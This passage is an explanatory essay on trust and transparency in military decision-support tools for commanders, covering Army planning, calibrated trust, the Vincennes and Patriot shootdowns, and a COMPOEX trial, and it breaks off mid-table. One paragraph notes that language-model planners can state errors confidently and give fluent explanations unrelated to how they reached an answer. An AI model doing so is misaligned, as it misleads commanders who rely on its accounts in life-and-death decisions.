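# Transparency and Trust in Military Decision-Support Models for Commanders Who Are Not Computing Experts

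## Commanders, staffs and the models that advise them

A military decision-support system is software that informs, simulates or recommends but leaves the decision to a person. Armed forces use such systems to track friendly and enemy units, plan supplies, play out battles in advance and compare plans. The idea predates the current interest in artificial intelligence. Tolk and Kunde (2010), in *Decision Support Systems*, describe studies for the German defence ministry, most of them from the 1990s, on putting simulations into brigade and division headquarters.

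Commanders make the final decision, and few of them are computing experts. A non-expert commander is an officer skilled in military judgement but without training in modelling, statistics or machine learning. Such an officer can question a subordinate who proposes a plan but cannot question most models in the same way, and may have only minutes to decide whether to rely on one. Soldiers and civilians can die if the commander follows bad advice or ignores good advice. What the commander needs to know depends on the kind of software and the stage of planning at which it is used.

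### How a staff plans

The US Army plans using a seven-step method called the military decision-making process. *The Future of Collaborative Human-Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making for Mission Planning* (Kase, Hung and colleagues, 2022) summarises how a headquarters receives a mission, analyses it, develops courses of action, war-games them, compares them, gets the commander's approval for one and writes the order. Staff officers, who gather information, prepare plans and advise the commander, do most of the work.

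In mission analysis, the staff works out what the higher headquarters wants and what stands in the way. Officers study the enemy, terrain, weather and civilians, list the unit's tasks and constraints, and separate facts from assumptions. Under *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015), a Center for Army Lessons Learned handbook for junior leaders, they also write the criteria for judging plans at this stage, before any plan exists. This makes it harder to pick criteria that suit a plan they already favour. Software that ranks plans also applies criteria, and someone outside the headquarters may have chosen them years earlier.

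A course of action is one candidate plan for carrying out the mission. The staff presents each one as a short statement and a sketch, and explains why the units are placed where they are, which events are critical, and which facts and assumptions have changed. The briefing also covers at least the enemy's most likely and most dangerous plans. If the commander rejects every option, the staff starts again. Commanders therefore already have a settled idea of what a justified plan looks like when they receive a machine's recommendation.

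War-gaming tests the surviving plans. The intelligence officer plays the enemy commander and tries to win, the operations officer plays the friendly force, and the staff works through each critical event as action, reaction and counteraction. The handbook warns players not to defend a plan just because they wrote it, and to wait until the game is over before comparing plans. The staff may use maps, sand tables or computer simulations, so a model can be one of the tools they use as they debate the plans.

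Harrell (2026), in *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, a US Army paper on large-scale combat operations, estimates that a properly manned division plans cell needs about two days for the full planning cycle. Lower down, the U.S. Army's *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning* (2025) describes junior leaders who must plan in one to two hours, short of sleep and unsure of the enemy, after courses that gave them four to eight hours. Pitts (2025), in *Planning*, reports that the Army's planning manual proposes 30 per cent of the available time for mission analysis and 20 per cent for developing courses of action, leaving half for everything else. When time runs short, the Center for Army Lessons Learned advises staffs to shorten steps without dropping any, and to war-game at least the decisive operation, the action on which the mission depends.

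Practice falls short of this. Harrell reports that in most of the large exercises Army trainers observe, divisions do not analyse their courses of action at all. Pitts, a retired colonel who coached units in Germany, describes late-night war games in which officers soon answer "no change" to every turn. The Army also has an official shortcut for use once fighting has begun. The Lightning Press' *Rapid Decision-Making and Synchronization Process (RDSP)*, a commercial guide to doctrine, explains that leaders using this process seek a timely and effective solution instead of the optimal one, rely on experience and intuition, and skip the comparison of courses of action. Staffs in a hurry therefore cut back the steps in which they would test a recommendation, at the same time as a fast tool is most tempting.

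### Four kinds of tool

Tolk and Kunde use NATO's division of decisions into simple ones, where knowing the facts gives the answer; automatable ones, where the answer would follow if the missing facts were supplied; and complex ones, which are left to the decision maker. They also observe that mathematical methods help most with routine, well-defined matters such as route planning, but commanders most need help with unique decisions under uncertainty.

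Current tools bridge that gap in different ways, and what the user cannot see differs between them. A model is opaque, or a black box, when its user cannot follow how it gets from inputs to output. The obstacle may be the code, the data, the assumptions or the learned weights.

Physics-based combat simulations compute movement, lines of sight and the effects of weapons. OneSAF, a US Army simulation that represents individual soldiers, tanks and helicopters on detailed terrain, is mostly of this kind. Specialists know the equations and can check many of them against measurements, but a commander cannot inspect the code, the databases behind the map or the rules that govern how simulated troops behave. Those rules are not based on physics. Kase and colleagues call OneSAF costly to set up and run, and note that even experienced soldiers need significant training to operate it. Tolk and Kunde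 say that a simulation used in a headquarters must adequately model every relevant process, run on validated data and take its starting position automatically from the command system. The display can look normal even when a simulation fails one of these requirements.

The main problem with social and political simulations is their assumptions. These programs, such as COMPOEX from the period of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, estimate how populations, parties or governments will respond to events. The code may be short enough to read in an afternoon, but if it has to calculate how far a new road raises support for a provincial governor, a modeller must supply the number because no law of nature does. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) draws a contrast with weather, which people have observed for centuries, measure well and understand physically, but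 can still predict reliably only about a week ahead. It cites research showing that few tactical or operational models outside physics have ever passed adequate validation. The warning also applies to campaign models, which forecast the outcome of whole campaigns and often mix physical calculation with statistical inference.

Machine-learned recognition picks out vehicles, ships or damaged buildings in images and other sensor data. The Maven Smart System, now in daily use across US commands, uses it. Training adjusts a large set of numerical weights until the model's outputs match labelled examples. Nobody writes a rule for recognising a tank, and a person who read every weight would not find one. These models tend to perform worse when the setting changes. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model that learned to spot flooded buildings from images of Houston, which would not necessarily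 work on Russian or German landscapes. Operators can sometimes, but not always, see the drop in performance.

Language-model planners take requests in ordinary language and draft courses of action, summarise intelligence or criticise a plan. Their weights are as unreadable as those of a recognition model, and their scope is often unclear. Probasco and colleagues describe vendors' demonstrations of something like an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, generates plans and sends commands to uncrewed vehicles. Unless someone specifies which of these tasks have passed testing, users will use the tool for the others too. However capable the model is, success at one task does not test its performance at another. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, adds that language models can present errors with confidence and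 fabricate justifications. If a commander asks such a tool why it gave an answer, its fluent explanation may have little to do with how it produced that answer.

Real products combine these kinds. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, define an AI decision-support system by six functions: it takes in varied data, generates information to suit each user, lets users build their own displays, automates steps in carrying out a decision, gives many people access to the same body of knowledge and connects directly to existing systems. One screen may therefore show a detected vehicle, a computed firing range and a drafted plan, each of which can be wrong for different reasons.

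### Who needs to know what

Transparency is the extent to which a user can find out what a system did, what data and assumptions it used, and what confidence it assigned to the result. An explanation is an account given to the user of why the system produced a particular output. Either can exist without the other. A simulation may come with a complete list of its assumptions but no explanation of why plan B beat plan A. A language model may give a persuasive explanation of its output even though nobody can inspect the process that produced it.

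Validation means testing whether a model represents the real world well enough for a stated use. For example, a terrain model may be valid for working out what a sniper on a given roof can see but useless for predicting whether the neighbours will report the sniper.

In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) review research on how people come to rely on machines and divide the information that supports trust into three categories. Performance covers what the automation does and how reliably, process covers how it works, and purpose covers why its designers built it and whether they intended it for the present use. People in different jobs need different amounts of each.

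A tester's job is to find a model's limits before anyone's life depends on it. Testers therefore need the most detail about process: the code, the training data, and results across many conditions, including bad weather, damaged sensors and an enemy who is trying to deceive.

A staff analyst works closer to the decision. The nine-person plans cell that Harrell describes for a US division includes one officer for operations research and systems analysis. That officer needs to know which data went into the model that morning, which assumptions most affect the ranking of plans, and whether reasonable changes to those assumptions would alter it.

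The commander needs the results of both inquiries in a form that takes minutes to absorb. They should cover what the tool is for, how well it has done in conditions like today's, what about today falls outside those conditions, and which assumption, if false, would reverse the advice. Probasco and colleagues suggest that commanders start with similar questions about whether the system's scope is well defined, whether its training data support its conclusions, and what the operator and machine can and cannot do together. A non-expert could not learn any of this from source code. This arrangement assumes that the commander has an analyst, but a company commander writes the company's order personally and has to rely on whatever the testers passed on.

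### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named the two basic failures misuse, which is relying on a system where it should not be relied on, and disuse, which is ignoring a system where it would have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene for 24 hours while a faulty automated navigation system took the ship off course and finally aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Parasuraman and Riley describe false alarms as a common cause of disuse, often arising because designers overlook how rare the danger is. If real attacks are very rare, even a good detector will produce mostly false warnings, and people start to ignore them.

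Each failure corresponds to a human tendency. Automation bias is the tendency to follow machine advice without checking it enough, and experimenters have measured its strength. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject sound advice because it came from a machine.

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a US Army Research Laboratory report, defines misuse and disuse by comparison with a rational decision maker, who relies on an automated aid whenever doing so maximises gains or minimises losses. Disuse is failing to rely on the aid in such cases, and misuse is relying on it in any others. By this standard, a person should rely on an aid that is often wrong if they would be wrong more often without it.

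Trust and reliance also differ. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability, and reliance as behaviour. A commander may trust a tool but have no time to use it. They want designers to aim for appropriate reliance, which more trust does not always bring. Appropriate reliance depends partly on calibrated trust, which is trust that matches how reliable the system is in the current situation. They also describe trust as having good resolution if it rises and falls as much as the tool's capability does, and high specificity if it attaches to a particular function at a particular time instead of to the whole system in general.

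An invented example shows the value of specificity. Suppose a tool recommends one of several plans, and it later becomes clear whether the choice was right. The tool is right 95% of the time in the three quarters of cases that resemble those its developers tested, and 35% of the time in the rest. The commander alone is right 70% of the time in both kinds of case.

| Commander's habit | Familiar cases (75% of total) | Unfamiliar cases (25% of total) | All cases |
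|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the tool | 95% | 35% | 80% |
| Never follow it | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Follow it only in familiar cases | 95% | 70% | 88.75% |

The last column weights each kind of case by its share: 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.80 for constant following, and 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.8875 for selective following. Compared with selective use, misuse in the unfamiliar cases lowers the weighted figure by 8.75 percentage points, and disuse in the familiar ones lowers it by 18.75. A commander who knows only the overall figure of 80% has good reason to always follow the tool. That commander's trust is correct on average, but too low in the familiar cases and far too high in the unfamiliar ones.

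Better engineering alone would not close the gap. Even if the developers made the tool perfect in familiar cases, a commander who always followed it would be right in 83.75% of cases, still fewer than with selective use of the original tool. Selective use requires some skill at telling familiar cases from unfamiliar ones. A commander who sorts both kinds correctly with probability *q* is right in 61.25 + 27.5*q* per cent of cases, which is better than always following the tool only when *q* exceeds about 0.68. A vague caution about "unusual conditions" may not be enough for a commander to reach that level. The mix of cases can change, especially against an enemy who seeks surprise. Once unfamiliar cases exceed about 42% of the total, always following the tool becomes worse than ignoring it, even if the software is unchanged. The calculation also counts all errors equally, although in war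 one error may cause a detour and another the loss of a battalion.

Explaining the tool's algorithm would not change any number in the table unless it helped the commander tell familiar cases from unfamiliar ones. For this commander, knowing where a tool fails can matter more than knowing how it works. But Lee and See point out that people can estimate a tool's performance from understanding how it works. A commander who learns that a detector's training images all came from desert has good reason to doubt it in a forest, even if nobody has tested it there.

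## Air defence errors in 1988 and 2003

Air defence crews sometimes have less than a minute to decide whether an approaching object is an enemy. On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The official investigations only partly support the contrast that writers on automation have since drawn between these cases, in which the *Vincennes* crew ignored a machine that was correct and the Patriot crews trusted one that was wrong.

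### Seven minutes on the *Vincennes*

The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a combat system that uses a powerful radar, computers and displays to track many aircraft at once and guide missiles to them. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. The tapes recorded the radar tracks, the transponder replies and most operators' button presses, but not what the captain and two of his senior officers called up on their consoles.

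The ship had been firing at Iranian gunboats since 06:43 Greenwich time. Flight 655 took off at 06:47, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with fighters. The ship's crew knew that Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend.

| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew said, did or later recalled |
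|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | New track at 47 nautical miles, with a Mode III transponder code | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 6,160 feet at 34 miles, still Mode III only | The identification supervisor announces a Mode II code and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 7,000 feet at 29 miles | The ship reports an F-14 to the task force commander; one officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
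| 06:52 | About 10,000 feet at 20 miles | The captain holds fire; some operators recall the altitude falling |
| 06:53 | 11,230 feet at 16 miles, then 12,000 feet at 14 | An operator starts to report a descent over the internal voice net |
| 06:54 | 12,950 feet at 10 miles as the first missile leaves; 13,500 feet at impact | Several people recall 7,000 to 8,000 feet |

The captain, Will Rogers, first learned of a possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. Flight 655 was climbing the entire time it was in the air.

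An operator who selected the aircraft's track could read its correct altitude on a small console display, beside its range, speed and course. The four large screens in front of Captain Rogers showed the aircraft's position, course and a typed label, but could not show altitude. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing, an operator had to compare its altitude with an earlier reading. Rogers was using his screen to follow the gunboats and did not usually read a console himself. His air-warfare adviser had a console directly in front of him but passed on the shouted reports of a descent without looking at it. The adviser later testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable, and that data meant nothing to him.

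Fogarty's team never established why the operator reported a descent. He may have read out ranges that others took for altitudes, or confused the two himself. This is plausible because the aircraft climbed from 11,000 to 13,000 feet as it closed from 16 miles to 10. The range and the altitude in thousands of feet were similar numbers, so a falling range mistaken for an altitude would have looked like a descent. Navy medical specialists instead proposed "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the operator was so sure he was watching an attack that he unconsciously distorted the data to fit.

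Another theory is that a change of track number led the crew to read the wrong plane's height. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, describes a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway. In this account, Aegis first numbered the airliner 4474, then automatically changed it to 4131, and the old number passed to a US Navy aircraft landing on a distant carrier. Anyone who asked for 4474 would have seen the Navy aircraft's height. Fogarty ruled out a crossover between tracks because the data link showed no double designation of 4131. But the US Department of Defense timeline shows that an operator selected 4474 for five seconds at 06:52 and got data on an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. The ship later reported a target speed of 445 knots, when Flight 655 was flying at about 380. The similar speeds may be a coincidence, but they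 are a reason not to dismiss Dotterway's account.

The ship's report after the action also gave the airliner's altitude as 7,800 feet. This figure may have a simpler explanation, because the tapes show that the airliner fell through that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit it.

### The code that pointed to a fighter

The mistaken identification of Flight 655 as an F-14 began with a device separate from the main Aegis track display. An aircraft's transponder answers radio challenges with a code. Military aircraft use Mode II, while both civilian and military aircraft use Mode III. Flight 655 replied only on Mode III, with code 6760, from take-off to impact.

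At about 06:50 the identification supervisor saw Mode II code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, on an indicator he used to challenge aircraft manually. The indicator picked up replies at a set range, which he had to adjust by hand as a target approached. He had left it set near the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Atmospheric conditions that day could have carried a reply from a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas. The investigators thought this was a plausible source but could not verify it. The main Aegis computer, which ties each reply to a particular track, never held a Mode II code for Flight 655.

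After the supervisor's announcement went out over the voice net, another operator typed "F-14" as the track's label on the large screen. From then on, the screen displayed one man's inference in the same way as the radar's measurements.

### Did Aegis identify the airliner?

Nothing in the investigation supports the claim by Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. *What is Human in Judgment?* offers the case as an example of the harm that algorithm aversion can do, but Aegis gave the crew no such identification to reject. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the investigation that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". That was left to human judgement, and the ship's radar operators could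 not even tell a large aircraft from a small one.

Aegis had the aircraft's position, climb and transponder code right. These suggested an airliner but did not prove it was one, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes used Mode III and flew along commercial routes. The officers who reviewed the case for the US Department of Defense disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft is not hostile, and thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. General George Crist of Central Command judged that the last false report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that the report was decisive, given the unanswered warnings and the gunboats. The captain of the frigate *Sides*, 18 miles away, judged that the same aircraft was no threat, and some of his crew thought it was an airliner,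 although it was not flying towards their ship.

Within weeks, a story took shape in which the machine was correct and the crew was mistaken. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounted that Crowe had first told the public the aircraft was diving and outside its normal air corridor. When Fogarty's findings leaked, the blame moved to the operators, and Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that they had misread the radar data. That account is accurate but incomplete, and it becomes misleading when people take the correct data to mean that the system knew what was happening.

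### Patriot over Kuwait and Iraq

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on such systems, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only when an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

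The Army took Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there is heavy friendly air traffic. Hawley calls its rules brittle in that setting, meaning they handle ambiguous cases badly, and adds that automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. Crews were initially told not to use it. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, they needed it against Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for step-by-step human control, and the Army came to trust it.

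The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait at 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes what followed. As the pilot began his descent, a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. Patriot classifies missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a transponder reply. Its programmers had written the classification rules to cover the many anti-radiation missiles in use worldwide, and a descending Tornado also fitted those rules. The crew sent a challenge and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path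 changed.

The British board of inquiry found that several failures contributed to the shootdown. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the aircrew had no cockpit warning of it. The Patriot battery lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted identification mode that all coalition aircraft used, although a power failure might have disabled that mode too. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could not see the wider air picture and relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery.

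The crew were fully trained, but their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust Patriot. It concentrated on generic threats and neglected the specific threat from Iraq and how to recognise false alarms. Hawley gives a similar account from the American side. The Army's own board criticised "rote drills" that replaced critical thinking. Major General Michael Vane, then head of air defence artillery, asked the Army Research Laboratory to investigate the losses and was concerned about "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*.

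After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted to review any engagement before launch. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that it could not fire. About a week later, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired without anyone having decided to shoot. The interceptor's seeker found no missile and locked on to a passing F/A-18. The Army's board recommended a reprimand because the director had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and influenced by hindsight.

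Between these two losses, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16. The pilot mistook the Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it, but no one was hurt.

Patriot did well against its intended targets. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, with eight successes and one probable success. Including the two friendly aircraft, there were 11 engagements, of which two, or 18%, hit friendly forces. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the error rate per flight was about one in 20,000. The two rates differ so much because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. A crew that knows only how well Patriot hits missiles does not know how often an object shown on the screen as a missile is something else.

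### Disuse, misuse and who was responsible

The unread altitude figures on the *Vincennes* count as disuse, but aversion does not explain them. The air-warfare adviser trusted his colleagues and did not think to check what they told him; he did not distrust Aegis. The same crew had earlier misused a machine by relying on it too much, when they accepted a stray code from the hand-operated indicator without asking why the main computer showed no such code.

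Misuse fits the Patriot cases better, and Hawley reports that his laboratory identified it as a major contributor. But it applies more to the organisation than to the operators. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a hostile symbol, no transponder reply and poor communications with anyone who knew more. The people who wrote the broad classification rules, chose the training and adopted automatic mode had years to think about false alarms. Hawley described these hazards of automation in a 1992 paper, and says that Army developers he spoke to at the time did not act on his warnings. In the F/A-18 case, the tactical director was working under a precaution against over-trust. The error arose because he did not know, or forgot, what his order would set off.

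The second loss also moved the Army's system from misuse to disuse. The Air Force barred Patriot units from engaging without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence, although ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for units to request it. In Hawley's view, this put Patriot out of action. The restriction did no harm only because, by luck, no more missiles came.

*Machine Failing* traces the causes further back, to how the contractors built the software. Matt Jaffe, a Vietnam veteran who worked on Aegis as an engineer in the 1970s, recalls shouting at his boss that it needed an indicator showing how fast altitude was changing. The Navy reviewed the written requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. Jaffe is one man recalling events decades later, so stronger evidence comes from the General Accounting Office, the auditing arm of Congress, whose staff did their interviews before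 the shootdown. They found that Aegis crews in sea trials could work out the direction, timing and type of the test threats in advance. Exercises before 2003 had likewise shown that Patriot was poor at telling friend from foe, and the Defense Science Board said it was puzzled that nobody had fixed this. Better design would have made both errors less likely, but it would have helped an officer who never looked at the console only if the designers had put the information where he was already looking.

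### What changed

After the *Vincennes* inquiry, Fogarty recommended that the Navy reconsider the design of the large screens to show altitude, and study how to make the hand-operated challenge device follow a selected track automatically. Crowe suggested adding an "ascending" or "descending" sign to the large screen and separating crucial data more clearly from the rest. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci's announcement that the Navy would modify its displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests. Crowe's sign would directly address the altitude error, but it would not correct a wrong label that a crew member had typed in.

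US Department of Defense investigators also wanted crews to train in crowded skies, with some target drones flying like airliners close to simulated attackers. Crowe thought a senior officer should confirm important reports, especially if they change just as the captain is about to fire. The reviewers found no culpable conduct. Crist issued a letter of censure to the air-warfare adviser, but his superiors had it withdrawn.

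Patriot's procedures changed more than its training. Hawley reports that the Army added oversight to its engagement decisions and accepted that the system can be wrong. Trainees now practise incidents like those of 2003 and learn to check why Patriot has classified a track as it has. But in 2017 courses were not much longer, crews still moved on before they became expert, and the Air Force still held authority over every Patriot shot. In tests of new software, similar incidents recurred when events did not follow the script. The Defense Science Board called for more operator control, with new software and displays to support it. The British Ministry of Defence said it was introducing a transponder check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of transponder failure.

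### What carries over to planning tools

A planning staff usually has hours or days, so it can make checks that the *Vincennes* crew could not. Crowe wrote that nobody in the heat of battle can double-check every piece of data, but a plans cell can assign one officer to read the model's inputs and compare them with what the briefer tells the commander. The lesson about displays is much the same for planning. The "F-14" label misled the crew because it looked like the other information on the display, so when a planning screen mixes several kinds of information, the commander needs to see which items were measured, which the software calculated and which a person typed in.

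A planning tool's default assumptions are much like Patriot's classification rules. Someone sets both in advance for general use, and neither appears in the output. The British board thought the Patriot rules should have matched the known threat from Iraq. A staff has time to check whether a planning model's defaults fit local conditions, if the tool lists them and someone knows what the local values should be. The F/A-18 case also applies to any planning software that carries out part of a decision automatically. Before approving a plan on screen, the commander should know whether approval also sends orders.

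Air defence training is harder to adapt to planning models. Hawley argues that crews must learn from experience when to trust a system, through "tough cases" that stretch their understanding. In air defence, trainers can build such cases from real errors, because investigators eventually find out what the object was. Analysts had a first answer from the *Vincennes* tapes within a week. A plan may take months to succeed or fail, and the staff never sees how the rejected plans would have turned out. If the chosen plan fails, the fault may lie with the model, the enemy, the weather or the troops. A staff could therefore use a misleading model for years without clear evidence of an error, and conclude that it was reliable. To approximate Patriot's post-2003 training, instructors would have to plant errors in exercises where they set the right answer, and staffs would have to write down the model's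 predictions before later events could distort their memory of them.

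## Simulations for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan

A planning model is even harder to check against events when it covers politics and society as well as combat. In Iraq and Afghanistan, US commanders needed to know how people would respond to a new police chief, a closed market or a rise in food prices. DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency, built a simulation of such responses together with Joint Forces Command, a headquarters that ran experiments for all the services. They called it COMPOEX, short for Conflict Modeling, Planning, and Outcomes Experimentation Program.

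### How a planner used COMPOEX

Hansberger, Spain and Schreiber (2014), in *A Human-Centered C2 Assessment of Model and Simulation Enhanced Planning Tools*, describe a process that began months before anyone simulated a plan. Regional experts and modellers first wrote a theory of the conflict, which set out who the actors were, what drove them to fight or cooperate, and what caused what. The modellers then turned the theory into linked models of politics, the economy, society, information and infrastructure.

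A planner first ran the models to see how the region would develop if the coalition changed nothing. The planner then placed diplomatic, informational, military or economic actions on a timeline in the Campaign Planning Tool, along with the resources they needed and their intended effects. The software fed the timeline into all the models and calculated how their variables would change over time, including side effects in areas that the plan did not target.

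The results appeared in a second program, the Option Exploration Tool. One view listed events that crossed a preset threshold, and another graphed chosen variables. If a variable moved in an unexpected direction, the planner could open a view that showed which variables had caused the change and which it affected. Suppose a plan designed to raise support for the government lowered it in the simulation. The planner might trace the fall to food prices, and the prices to a road that the plan had closed to civilian lorries. The planner could then reopen the road and run the plan again.

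COMPOEX therefore let its users see much of what happened inside a run, but they could trace a result only as far as the links that the modellers had assumed. A planner could learn from the software that support had fallen because prices rose, but not whether Afghans really blamed their government for high prices.

### Two weeks with 25 planners

Hansberger and colleagues, most of them at the Army Research Laboratory, studied a two-week trial in which 17 planners and eight senior mentors used COMPOEX to plan for stability in the Afghanistan region. Fifteen participants had military backgrounds and ten came from government or civilian careers. Together they had 412 years of military experience but only 31.5 years of experience with Afghanistan, all of it held by 13 of them. After a week of training, they spent a week planning in teams for reconstruction, governance and security, led by a commander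 and two deputies.

In the planning week, the teams tried out 592 different actions, about one every four minutes. They finished ten "effects", changes they wanted to make in the region, combined them into one plan and began work on six more. They also noticed that public messaging mattered to every team, so they added a fourth line of effort to deal with it. A separate cell planning for Afghanistan by traditional methods had worked from a standard list of 150 actions and produced five effects in more than two months.

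The researchers measured understanding by asking participants how closely concepts such as the Afghan government and regional power brokers were related. Software converted the answers into a network, which the researchers compared with the network of a former special adviser to the US embassy in Kabul. Over nine days, the similarity between the networks nearly doubled.

Trust in the models stayed near the middle of a seven-point scale. Senior mentors trusted the models more than planners did, and the gap widened as the mentors' trust rose slightly and the planners' fell. Participants rated the models' value for predicting the situation at about 4, the neutral point, and their value for exploring it well above that. On a usability scale from 0 to 100, they rated the Option Exploration Tool at 60 and both the Campaign Planning Tool and a third program, Sandbox, at 54.

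Hansberger and colleagues concluded that COMPOEX "consistently had positive results" and appeared to support planning. They also called their findings "only suggestive", because the trial lacked full experimental controls.

### How far the results support that conclusion

The trial had no control group of similar people doing the same work without COMPOEX. The traditional cell was a poor substitute because it had different members, prepared a different kind of database and had an unknown amount of help from Afghanistan experts. The researchers calculated that the COMPOEX team spent 62.5 person-hours per effect by dividing 1,000 hours of planning by 16 effects, but six of those effects were unfinished. Dividing by the ten finished effects gives 100 hours, and including the 745 hours spent on the theory and the models raises the figure to about 175. Counting the training week, when some of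 the work on the effects took place, would raise it further. COMPOEX may still have been quicker than traditional planning, but nobody could check whether the resulting plan would have worked in Afghanistan.

Participants' understanding may have risen for reasons other than COMPOEX. They had read background papers and spent two weeks discussing Afghanistan with colleagues, some of whom knew it well, and a seminar with no software might have taught them as much. One result does favour COMPOEX. After the traditional cell had supported Afghanistan missions for four weeks, its members' understanding was only about as similar to the embassy adviser's as the COMPOEX participants' had been at the start. However, the researchers measured that cell only once, so they could not tell whether its members were learning more slowly or had started further behind. The test also measures agreement with one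 expert, who may have been wrong about some things.

Hansberger and colleagues took the middling trust scores as a sign that participants neither overtrusted nor distrusted the models. The scores are not evidence of this, because the right level of trust depends on the models' accuracy, which the trial did not measure. If the models were inaccurate about Afghan politics, 4 out of 7 was too high. The split between planners and mentors might be a warning, because planners who worked closely with the models may have seen faults that were not visible in the finished results. The trial did not test this explanation.

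One statement in the trust questionnaire dealt directly with transparency, "I am familiar with how the MRM generates its models." MRM, or multiresolution model, was the researchers' name for COMPOEX's linked models. The researchers averaged the answers into the general trust score and published no separate result. They did not report whether people who understood the models better trusted them more or less, although their data could have shown this.

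A second questionnaire shows more clearly what COMPOEX was good for. Participants gave clearly favourable answers to four of its 15 statements, all of which said that the software let them try out actions, individually or in combination. They gave clearly unfavourable answers to two, doubting that the models suited strategic planning and that the plan had enough branches "to account for multiple theories and ambiguity in some data". The average answer on whether planners had identified and challenged key assumptions was not clearly different from neutral. The doubts came mainly from the civilian and government participants, and these doubts deserve some weight because politics and economics made up much of what the models covered.

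Three outside experts also rated COMPOEX above traditional planning on four points. They rated traditional methods from general experience before the planning week, and rated COMPOEX after watching it in use. These ratings cannot establish that COMPOEX is better, because there were only three raters and they knew which method they were judging. None of the ratings concerned the accuracy of the models.

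The evidence is least certain for the commander and the two deputies, who spent less time with the tools as the planning week went on. The researchers interpreted this as normal delegation, in which leaders first learned the software and then directed the planners who used it. They based this partly on their finding that the leaders' contact with the planning teams rose as their time with the tools fell.

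That pattern would look much the same if the leaders had lost interest. They may have found the tools awkward, as the usability scores suggest, or had less time for them as the deadline approached. They may also have settled on a plan and seen no reason to test it further. Counting how often leaders asked planners for new runs, and how often a result changed their minds, would have helped to separate these explanations. The researchers attributed the governance team's declining contact with COMPOEX's support staff to growing skill, but people who use a tool less also need less help with it.

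Even if the leaders were delegating, they were no longer using the views that traced causes. They would have had to rely on planners to tell them which assumptions a result depended on, and the planners were themselves losing trust in the models.

### Exploring a conflict and predicting it

Hansberger and colleagues wanted people to use COMPOEX to explore a conflict, and regarded prediction as a secondary use at best. For example, someone using a model to explore a coalition plan to build a road would ask what would have to be true for the road to help and what might make it backfire, rather than asking what will happen if the coalition builds it.

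In an invented example, a staff wants to raise support for a provincial governor and can afford either 40 kilometres of road or better police pay. In its model, each 10 kilometres of road adds *g* percentage points of support, but insurgent attacks on the building sites reduce support by 6 points in total, so the road changes support by 4*g* − 6 points. Better police pay adds 4 points. The modellers have set *g* at 3, but the experts they consulted gave values from 1 to 4.

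| Support gained per 10 km of road (*g*) | Effect of the road | Effect of police pay |
|---|---|---|
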